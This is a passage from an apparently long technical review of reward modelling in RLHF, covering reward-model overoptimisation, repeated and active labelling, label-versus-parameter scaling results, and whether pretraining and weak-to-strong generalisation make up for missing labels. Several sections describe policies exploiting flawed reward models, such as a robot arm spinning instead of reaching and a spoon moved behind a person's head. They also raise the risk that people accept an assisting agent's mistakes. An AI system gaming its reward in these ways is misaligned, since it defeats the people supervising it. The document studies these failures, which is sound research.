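Combining the labels from all rounds gave the best results, but it also gave the last reward model four times as many labels as the first. Wolf and colleagues also trained reward models on only the latest round, and these avoided the collapse too, with no more labels than the first reward model. This suggests that labels from the optimised policy are more useful than the same number from the starting policy.

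In these comparisons, the policy was reset to its original parameters at the start of each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A better reward model therefore doesn't necessarily correct a policy that has already learned from a worse one.

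Developers can also update both models much more often. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared four procedures on a policy with 9 billion parameters.

- Offline: every answer for labelling comes from the starting policy.
- Periodic: the developers retrain the reward model and the policy after every 25,600 comparisons, and then collect answers from the new policy.
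- Online: both models change slightly after every 64 comparisons.
- Information-directed: this adds a rule for choosing pairs to the online procedure. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer the labeller will choose. Out of 16 answers to a prompt, the procedure selects the pair on which these predictions vary most.

In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark is positive or negative. The predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral." Labelling the first pair would give the reward model little information about the right answer.

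The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline procedure with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues predict that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones, but they extrapolated this thousandfold gain from fitted curves, since the experiment used only 200,000 training prompts. The measured tenfold gain has several causes, including a change to the training rule that stopped performance from collapsing after many online updates. A simulated labeller, built from the Gemini 1.5 Pro model and real human feedback, supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so the experiment does not show how well the policies would do with people.

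### Which comparisons to label

Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which labels are worth collecting, because resolving it may not change what the policy does. If a reward model is unsure which of two terrible answers is worse, labelling that pair does little to improve a policy that would give neither. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, therefore direct comparisons at the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. In a simplified model of RLHF, they prove that total regret (the accumulated shortfall from the best policy) over T rounds grows no faster than about T^((b+1)/(b+2)), where b is a positive setting that balances reward against movement away from the data. With b = 1, a thousand times as many rounds would cut the bound on the average shortfall per round tenfold.

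Pairs with a large predicted difference in quality may also be useful. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) drew answers from 30 language models and tested several rules for choosing which two to compare. Their two new rules take uncertainty into account and select pairs in which one answer may be much better than the other. With as little as a sixth of the labels, the resulting datasets matched or beat those from fixed rules. A large language model did the labelling.

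The strongest evidence against carefully selecting which pairs to label comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It tested a selection rule in online direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons of its own recent answers without a separate reward model. The rule chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest implied difference in reward. Across four policies with up to 7 billion parameters, the rule had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of labelling and updating took about 20 times as long.

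Active selection helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When Oh and colleagues trained it to be harmless, random selection reduced its accuracy on standard tests by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one of the judges, because some training runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed. The stronger models gained much less from active selection.

These results are consistent with the case for labelling new regions, because both of Oh and colleagues' methods labelled answers from the current policy and differed only in how they chose among them. The results suggest that the region the policy has reached is already so informative that random pairs from it are good enough. However, Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and Asghari and colleagues used a different one, choosing pairs by the disagreement among a reward model's predictions. Together, the studies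 support collecting labels from the current policy more strongly than they support any particular way of choosing among its answers.

Disagreement can also be misleading. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing clips by ensemble disagreement led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing them at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a similar problem with a newer method. On two of 12 simulated control tasks, selection by disagreement did much worse than random selection.

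Some methods change which answers the policy produces, as well as which ones people label. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) belongs to a line of work that adds a bonus to the policy's objective to steer it towards uncertain but possibly valuable answers. The bonus makes sense only while people are still labelling answers, because uncertainty becomes a reason to penalise an answer once labelling stops.

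### Cost, danger and the limits of human judgement

Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Expert labels cost far more. In medical assistance, for example, each label may require specialist knowledge and careful thought (*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, 2026). Choosing what to label matters most in such fields, because a tenfold saving in labels could justify a lot of extra computing. However, the studies that report large savings used simulated labellers or language models instead of experts.

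Some behaviour is too dangerous to try. People can mark down a harmful answer without acting on it, but a robot or an agent that controls real accounts may do damage before anyone labels what it did. ReQueST avoids this risk when it trains the reward model, but it still needs data for its generative model. Reddy and colleagues collected these data with random actions, which could also lead to unsafe states. They point out that developers could instead train the generative model on safe demonstrations or records of past failures, and that the same model can serve many later tasks.

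The hardest cases are those that people cannot judge even when they see them. In the Atari game Qbert, an agent trained with human labels failed to get past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as AI systems' answers grow more complex, and suggest having a person check an AI system's explanation of why one answer is better. Leike and colleagues similarly argue that judging a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as answering the question, but judging an explanation is usually easier than writing one.

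Leike and colleagues propose extending this idea through recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones. People could then label regions they cannot judge unaided. But if an agent's own reward model is wrong about part of the evaluation, people may accept the agent's mistakes, and the next reward model would then learn from systematically wrong labels.

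## Experiments that vary model size and the number of labels

Fluri and colleagues' theorems concern the worst case. To find out what ordinary training produces, researchers have trained reward models with different numbers of parameters or labels and measured how well each one works. More labels usually helped if the labels were good. Larger reward models also often did better with the same labels, sometimes on answers quite unlike the labelled ones.

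### A reward model in place of the labellers

An experiment on overoptimisation has to measure the true reward of many thousands of optimised answers, and human labellers are too slow and expensive for that. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced them with a large, fixed reward model, called the gold model. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels alone. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. They defined the gold score as the true reward, so they could measure the true reward of any answer, including answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

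The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project to train language models on human preferences. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons between a policy's answers and kept a tenth for testing. The answer with the higher gold score always won, so a single score determined every choice and the labels contained no noise or systematic mistakes. A proxy's errors could therefore come only from approximation error, training error or missing labels.

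The drawback is that the gold model's scores can differ from human judgment. One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, a proxy with 12 million parameters gives its highest score to "A sponge", the usual answer. With 100 draws, the top answer is a sentence about tornadoes, which has a negative gold score. With 30,000 draws, it is a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scores at 0.55, above the sponge's 0.48. The experiment therefore counts the pothole answer as the better one, though most people would disagree.

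### Two curves for overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. They found that two formulas fit the average gold score R, which is 0 for the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate at which the true reward rises, and β is how quickly this rate declines as the policy moves away from the starting policy. The other formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the starting policy. Its α is the value of R at d = 1.

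The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), with a maximum of R = α²/(4β). Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. The true reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws, and the gain falls to zero by d = 5. If β is 0.1 instead, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. Reaching that point would take about 200 billion draws, so in practice nobody would see the true reward fall.

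Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 draws, and the formula predicted the new results well.

They also interpret the two coefficients. Suppose a proxy's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. When someone selects answers by proxy score, the share of the apparent gain that is real equals the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, a rise of 4 in the proxy score brings a rise of 2 in the true reward. Errors of this kind make optimisation less effective but can never make the true reward fall, so they affect α.

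The true reward does fall, so either the errors do not follow such a curve or they get worse as the policy moves away. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy's answers leave the proxy's training distribution, and that β mostly measures this. They did not test this explanation directly. Rare but extreme errors could also produce a fall, as the flawed answers did in the earlier best-of-n example.

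### Larger proxies with the same labels

Larger proxies led to less overoptimisation when the training data was fixed at 90,000 comparisons and the policy at 1.2 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. If β measures errors on unfamiliar answers, the larger proxies did better on those answers without additional labels. This counts against the simplest form of the claim, that adding parameters only reduces approximation error.

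The fall in β has at least two possible explanations. Larger proxies may have had less approximation error, which could account for part of the fall. The smallest proxies had 2,000 times fewer parameters than the gold model and may have been unable to represent its scores even on familiar answers. Gao and colleagues had also trained two even smaller proxies, with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left them out because they did little better than chance. The other explanation is that larger pretrained networks extrapolate better from the same labels. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because every proxy was smaller than the gold model.

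The trend also cannot continue indefinitely in this form. The coefficients changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase lowered β by about the same amount. If this continued, β would eventually reach zero and then become negative, and the true reward would rise without limit.

The two optimisers also test the reward model on different kinds of answers. Best-of-n can only return answers that the starting policy sometimes gives, so the labels cover the region these answers come from, although the best of 60,000 may resemble nothing in the dataset. Reinforcement learning can produce answers that the starting policy would practically never give.

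Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy and found that the larger policy did not make overoptimisation worse. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Because the comparison covers only two policies, it is weak evidence for a general rule.

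### More labels, or more passes over the same labels

Below about 2,000 comparisons, no proxy of any size did much better than chance. Above this threshold, all of them improved with more labels, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The threshold was roughly the same for all sizes, although a larger network might be expected to need fewer labels before it learns anything. Gao and colleagues add that this result contradicts some of OpenAI's other findings, so it may be specific to their set-up.

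A small dataset also means fewer training steps, which could explain the poor results. To check this, the study compared three ways of training, averaging the results over proxies of different sizes. A proxy that gives both responses equal probability has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, and four passes over the same data gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes as many steps as those four passes, gave 0.655. The three extra passes over the small dataset made no difference to the gold score after optimisation, while the new comparisons raised it substantially. This is good evidence that the proxies did poorly because they lacked information about the reward, not because they were trained for too few steps.

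Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with the claim. They suspected that two proxies with the same loss on the test comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, even if one was a large model trained on few labels and the other a small model trained on many. Their data weakly supported this. If it is true, parameters and labels can partly replace each other, at least above the threshold. However, the test comparisons came from the same source as the training ones, and a low loss on such comparisons does not always mean that a reward model is robust.

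The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of the benefit of repeated labelling. Suppose the developers split the total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy on fresh labels before each one. Assume that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

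With k rounds, the gain over a single round is βd log k. Two rounds add 0.69βd and four add 1.39βd, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. Because the gain is proportional to β, fresh labels help most when the proxy extrapolates badly, but they don't reduce the errors that affect α.

The formula must fail for very large k, because it puts no upper limit on reward. It is roughly consistent with Wolf and colleagues' experiment, in which the benefit shrank after the third round. The formula predicts that going from one round to two adds more than twice as much as going from three to four. But the experiment is only weak evidence for the formula, since many other formulas also predict a shrinking benefit.

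### A bound that does not depend on the proxy

Gao and colleagues could not find as clean a rule for the number of labels as for the number of parameters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived such a rule from a simplified model of the problem in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

In their model there is a large stock of possible answers. Each has a true reward R drawn independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. Someone compares M pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The policy sees the comparisons and picks a suitable answer, but its average KL divergence from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards cannot exceed K. Its average gain in true reward, Δ, then satisfies

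Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K comes from a standard inequality between averages under two probability distributions. For any positive number t,

tΔ ≤ K + log E₀[e^(t(R − μ))],

where E₀ is the average under the base policy. Because the base policy chooses without knowing the rewards, its answer's reward follows the same bell curve as any other, and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

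The limit from the labels depends on how many answers the comparisons include. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which at most 2pM on average suit the prompt. Any other answer has an expected reward of μ whatever the labels are, so choosing it brings no expected gain. The policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best suitable answer among those in the comparisons. Let Z be that answer's reward minus μ, or 0 if there is no suitable answer with an above-average reward. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over these answers, so its average is at most

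1 + 2pM·e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, the average of e^(tZ) is at least e^(t × average of Z). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of Z is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This bound is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value over t is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Suppose p = 0.01 and K is large enough not to limit the gain. The gain is then at most 4.17σ with 300,000 comparisons and at most 4.69σ, about 12% more, with ten times as many. Doubling the first limit would take roughly 65 quadrillion comparisons. Increasing K does not help once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), which is 8.7 nats for 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with the logarithm of pM.

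Aouad and colleagues also prove that if someone picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, a suitable policy gains at least about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when both K and p√(2M) are large. This guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2. The same results hold for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, although noise can increase the number of comparisons needed to get this close to the upper bound.

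The proof does not restrict how the policy uses the comparisons, so the upper bound applies to every proxy, regardless of its size or training. Within this model, therefore, no number of added parameters can replace labels.

But the conclusion depends on the assumption that the rewards of different answers are independent, which is false for real answers. Under this assumption, a label on one answer gives no information about any answer outside the comparison, even one that differs by a single comma. The model therefore rules out generalisation between similar answers, which is the main reason to train a network.

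The bound can fail badly without this assumption. Suppose each answer has a known feature z that follows a standard normal distribution, and the true reward is either σz for every answer or −σz for every answer. A single noiseless comparison shows which is true, and the policy can then choose the best of 1,000 suitable answers, for an average gain of 3.24σ. With p = 0.01 and M = 1, the bound would be only 0.2σ. In this example, a model class that builds in the right connection between answers helps far more than a large number of labels.

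### How well the bound predicts trained proxies

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy size and type of label, they trained ten proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They measured the highest average gold score each proxy reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers drawn per prompt. They also tried weighting the sampled answers exponentially by proxy score, as the best policy under a KL penalty would.

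If K does not limit the gain and pM is large, the peak should rise roughly in proportion to √(log M). Aouad and colleagues fitted a + b√(log M) to the peaks and obtained the following values of R², the share of the variation in the peaks that the fitted curve explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Best-of-n | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
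| 1.7 billion | Noiseless | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The 97% to 99% range in the paper's abstract covers only the noiseless labels. In the noisy condition, about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Aouad and colleagues did not test the largest proxy on noisy labels.

The results clearly show that returns to additional labels diminish quickly. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, a curve proportional to M had an R² of only 0.571, and one proportional to √M had 0.803. The exact formula is less certain. A log M curve reached 0.990 for the same proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the predicted √(log M) curve. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The two curves are hard to distinguish because their shapes are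 so similar between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

The number of prompts grew with the number of labels, because every prompt contributed 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset contained two prompts and the largest 1,000. The benefit of more labels could therefore come partly or mostly from the greater variety of prompts. The test prompts came from the same collection of real users' questions to chatbots as the training prompts, so the experiment tests the reward models in a region that the labels cover.

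R² measures how well the formula fits each proxy's curve, so a small proxy can have as high an R² as a large one while reaching much lower rewards. The paper's appendix plots the peaks for each size, but Aouad and colleagues do not discuss whether larger proxies reach higher peaks with the same labels. Their analysis therefore supports the claim that additional labels have diminishing value and does not settle the effect of size.

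The good fit also doesn't show that the independence assumption is harmless. None of the test prompts appeared in training, so almost none of the test answers can have appeared in a comparison. If rewards were independent, the labels would have been useless for these prompts. But the proxies found better answers as M grew, so they were generalising from the labelled answers to others.

Aouad and colleagues describe p as a rough measure of how well labels on some prompts carry over to others. If so, p may depend on the proxy. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 has the same effect on the bound as collecting ten times as many labels. A larger proxy that generalised better could therefore have a higher p and gain more from the same comparisons, without contradicting the formula.

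### Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both started from language models, and their proxies were usually smaller than the gold model. The effect of missing labels is easier to isolate in a small simulated task where the reward model clearly has enough capacity. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons in each of three robot tasks. A program chose between trajectories according to a known true reward, and the reward models' inputs contained everything needed to work out that reward.

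| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models were about as accurate on the test comparisons as on the training ones, so overfitting doesn't explain the failures. Poor optimisation by reinforcement learning doesn't explain them either. In the reaching task, the bad policy folded up the robot arm and spun it quickly instead of reaching for the target, but the learned reward gave it an average score of 45 and the good policy only 3.4.

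The feeding task shows how this can happen. Let z be the distance of the spoon in front of the person's mouth, with negative values behind it. A simplified true reward is −|z|, which is highest at the mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where z is positive and −|z| equals −z. The learned reward behaved more like −z, and the robot tried to move the spoon behind the person's head. At z = −5, the true reward is −5 but −z is 5. More comparisons with the spoon in front of the face would not distinguish the two functions, but a few with the spoon behind the head would.

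In the paper's reaching task, the true reward does not depend on the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, and performance improved greatly when the reward model no longer received them. Removing inputs reduces the range of functions a network can represent, whereas adding parameters increases it. This remedy requires someone to know which inputs are irrelevant.

Language models rely on similar shortcuts, and smaller ones seem to rely on them more. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and two related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. In these methods the policy implies a reward, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is high for answers that have become more likely during training. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

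The smallest model moved much further from its starting point and began to overoptimise almost at once. The largest was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none with one of the three methods. Rafailov and colleagues also found that answer length alone explained much more of the variation in the implied reward for the smallest model than for the other two. They suggest that models with little capacity rely on simple features such as length, which are misleading on unfamiliar answers.

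If that is right, approximation error and missing labels are related problems. A network too small to represent quality may learn length instead, which may fit the labelled answers well enough. A larger network can learn something closer to quality and so extrapolate better from the same labels. But the policy and the implied reward share one network in this experiment, so the larger models also wrote better answers. Gao and colleagues kept the policy fixed, so their experiment gives clearer evidence about the reward model alone.

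Rafailov and colleagues point out that larger models still face the same lack of information. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely at the start. A beats B in one of the dataset's two comparisons, and B beats A in the other. Any policy that gives A and B equal probabilities minimises the loss. Such a policy may split all the probability between A and B, or give almost all of it to C, which appears in neither comparison. In a small simulation, all three methods moved probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

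### Reward models trained on millions of comparisons

Recent studies have used many more comparisons than the 90,000 in Gao and colleagues' study. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and used readers' votes as labels. It trained models of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters and tested them on 12 sets of comparisons from other sources. None of the training labels came from those sources, though the models had probably read similar text during pretraining.

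The results depended on the kind of test.

- When the worse answer contained a planted error or missed the point of the question, the loss fell steadily with more labels for all three sizes.
- When the question had a checkable answer, as in mathematics or programming, the 1.5-billion model did not learn to generalise to any of the six test sets. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two but got worse on some harder ones. The 72-billion model improved consistently on all of them.
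- When the labels recorded personal or AI judgements of overall quality, more training did not reduce the loss at any size.

The tests with checkable answers are strong evidence against the simple form of the claim. All three models had the same labels, but only the largest could use forum votes to judge answers across all of these unfamiliar test sets. Additional labels from one source also made some of the 7-billion-parameter model's judgements elsewhere worse.

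Labels also transferred surprisingly well between subjects. Wang and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on comparisons from all of StackExchange and another on comparisons from its mathematics board alone. The models averaged 71.7% and 71.6%, respectively, over five general benchmarks. A reward model can therefore sometimes predict rewards well in regions without labels, and the number of labelled subjects can be a poor guide to how far it will generalise.

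Wang and colleagues found the same reliance on answer length as Rafailov and colleagues, and it declined as model size and the amount of training data increased. Early in training, a model chose correctly in 82% of pairs where the longer answer was better, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one was. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose. The declining reliance on length may partly explain the flat results on overall quality, because some of the quality labels favoured longer answers. After Wang and colleagues corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three test sets, but additional training brought no clear improvement.

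Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, varied the quality of the labels as well as the size of the network. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after people and language models checked them. They then used this set to train reward models from two language model families, Qwen3 and Llama 3. The Qwen3 versions achieved these averages over seven benchmarks.

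| Parameters | Average score | Score when style favours the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 54.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 59.7 |
| 4 billion | 77.8 | 67.9 |
| 8 billion | 79.3 | 70.1 |

The last column comes from a benchmark that includes pairs in which the worse answer is presented more impressively. Larger models improved more on these pairs than on average, which again suggests that they depend less on superficial features.

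Better labels could outweigh a large difference in model size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8. In an earlier version of the dataset, 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to score above 73.8. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the small dataset that the researchers had started with.

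The method of checking also mattered. Liu and colleagues found that filtering the labels with language models raised the average score by only 0.1 points in one trial, while human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate trial, checking by people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 for people who also had detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools. After each round, the researchers looked for new pairs similar to those the current reward model had judged wrongly, a step that resembles the targeted labelling in the previous section.

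These benchmarks are weaker evidence about unlabelled regions than Wang and colleagues' tests. The training pairs come from over 40 sources, so many test questions probably resemble labelled ones, and most of the benchmarks measure choices between given answers instead of the behaviour of an optimised policy. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against relying on a single benchmark. Across 31 open reward models, a rise from about 80 to over 90 on the most popular benchmark did not reliably come with better scores on the others.

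Their results also show that a reward model's performance depends on more than its number of parameters. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8, while the Qwen3 model of the same size averaged 79.3, although both learned from the same 26 million pairs. This 6.5-point difference is larger than the gain from increasing the Qwen3 model from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, and it must come mostly from the language models that the researchers started with.

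## Whether pretraining can stand in for missing labels

Developers build a reward model from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, including product reviews, letters of complaint, medical leaflets and arguments about right and wrong. Much of this text reflects what people value, often on subjects that no preference label covers. Larger language models also predict the same text more accurately, so they presumably learn more from it. This is the most serious objection to the claim that size cannot make up for missing labels, because that claim rests on three premises in which preference labels are the only evidence about the reward.

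Suppose no labeller has seen an answer about drug interactions. The language model was still pretrained on package leaflets and case reports, so its internal representation may place a dangerous answer about medicines close to other dangerous advice, such as a suggestion to mix bleach with ammonia. If labellers have marked down bad advice about cleaning products, the reward model can give the medical answer a low score too.

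In a Gaussian process, pretraining can greatly affect how much a label on one answer reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the rewards of two answers each have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with correlation ρ. One exact label on the first answer reduces the variance of the second to 1 − ρ². If ρ = 0.1, the variance is still 0.99, but if pretraining raises ρ to 0.95, it falls to about 0.10. A label of 2 on the first answer then gives the second a predicted reward of 1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.31. This prediction is good if the representation groups answers by what people value, but wrong despite its small standard deviation if the representation groups a careful medical answer with a fluent but dangerous one.

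### A preference for simple functions

A related argument is that large networks extrapolate well because training favours simple functions. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) cites several studies of this "simplicity bias", in which networks trained by gradient descent first learn the simpler functions that fit the data. If the true reward is also simple, such a function may be right even far from any label. In the polynomial example with three labels, a preference for the lowest degree selects the correct quadratic even if the class also contains cubics. Extra parameters then do no harm, because training rarely selects the complicated functions they make available.

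But the simplest function that fits can also be wrong, like the straight line through only two labels, or −z in place of −|z| in the robot feeding task.

Simplicity also depends on the features available. If a network already has |z| as a feature, −|z| is as simple as −z. Pretraining may turn "polite" or "dangerous" into a single feature, making a reward based on it easy to learn. A preference for simple functions therefore helps most when the true reward is simple in terms of the pretrained features, which depend on the pretraining text as well as the size of the network.

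### When unlabelled text helps

Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled inputs with many unlabelled ones, and theorists study when the unlabelled ones reduce the number of labels needed. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál studied a learner that knows exactly how often each input occurs. They proved that, for some basic classes of functions on a line and a smooth distribution of inputs, this knowledge cuts the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2. To do better, the learner needs strong assumptions about how the labels relate to the inputs. For example, knowing that most answers are between 100 and 200 words long doesn't show whether people like answers of that length.

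A common assumption is that inputs form clusters whose members all share a label. Suppose answers form 20 clusters, each either good or bad. With enough unlabelled answers, a learner can find the clusters, and it then needs only one correct label in each to label every other answer. If nobody labels an answer in one of the clusters, the learner can't determine that cluster's label, no matter how many unlabelled answers it sees. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, even under a strong version of this assumption, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to the number of clusters.

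They also prove that a learner who ignores the unlabelled inputs needs at most about d times as many labels, where d is the number of input dimensions. Language models represent text with thousands of dimensions, so under this bound unlabelled text could still greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

The cluster assumption can mislead even when the data do come from two distinct groups. In one of the paper's examples, bad inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and equally common good inputs follow one with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The best threshold between them is about 1.66, which misclassifies 8.5% of inputs. A learner that puts the boundary where inputs are rarest would choose about 2.36 and misclassify 10.7%. (The paper gives 0.17 and 0.21, which are the sums of the two groups' error rates and not their averages.)

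Other theorists are more optimistic. *Unlabeled data* identifies large classes of problems in which semi-supervised learning clearly beats learning from labels alone, and *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* disputes the common view that the benefit is marginal without such assumptions. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) concluded in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* that researchers still did not fully understand when unlabeled data helps.

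Pretraining text is also more informative than the unlabelled inputs in these theorems, because it contains judgements. A forum post that thanks someone for clear instructions is evidence that the instructions were good, even though nobody collected it as a preference label. When a reward model correctly scores answers on a subject that labellers never covered, it may have learned to do so from thousands of such posts. The preference labels alone still don't determine those scores, but other data can help determine them.

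Scaling can therefore help a pretrained reward model with unlabelled inputs. A larger language model has usually extracted more from its text, and its developers have often trained it on more text as well. Both differences may help explain why Gao and colleagues' larger proxies overoptimised less, and why only the largest model in *WorldPM* learned to judge mathematics and programming answers from forum votes. To separate the effect of size from that of extracted information, researchers have to vary the pretraining while keeping the number of parameters fixed.

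### Strong models trained on weak labels

Pretraining can also compensate for labels that are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured this at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining computation spanned seven orders of magnitude. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and used its predictions to label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on these flawed labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, and called its performance the ceiling. The main measure is the performance gap recovered,

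PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5. A student that copied all of its supervisor's predictions would have a PGR of 0.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. Burns and colleagues also added a loss term that encourages a student to make confident predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Pretraining compensated least for bad labels in reward modeling, the task most relevant here. Reward models trained on comparisons of ChatGPT answers usually had a PGR around 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

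Longer training on weak labels can also undo the benefit. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against correct labels often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 0.05, but finding it requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited weak labels the student would copy the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and recommends against training the student for too long.

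Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, provide better evidence on whether the benefit comes from size or from pretraining. They tested hundreds of checkpoints (versions saved during pretraining) from two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early in pretraining, the students failed to outperform their weak supervisors, but after a fairly abrupt change they succeeded. Since all checkpoints of a given model have the same number of parameters, size alone was not enough.

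Yao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the correct label depends on a single direction in a space of d dimensions. A random starting direction has a correlation of about 1/√d with the right one, or 0.01 when d = 10,000. They adapt an earlier theorem to show that, if the target has no overall linear or quadratic trend, training from such a start makes almost no progress toward the right direction when d is large and the number of labels is proportional to d, even if every label is correct.

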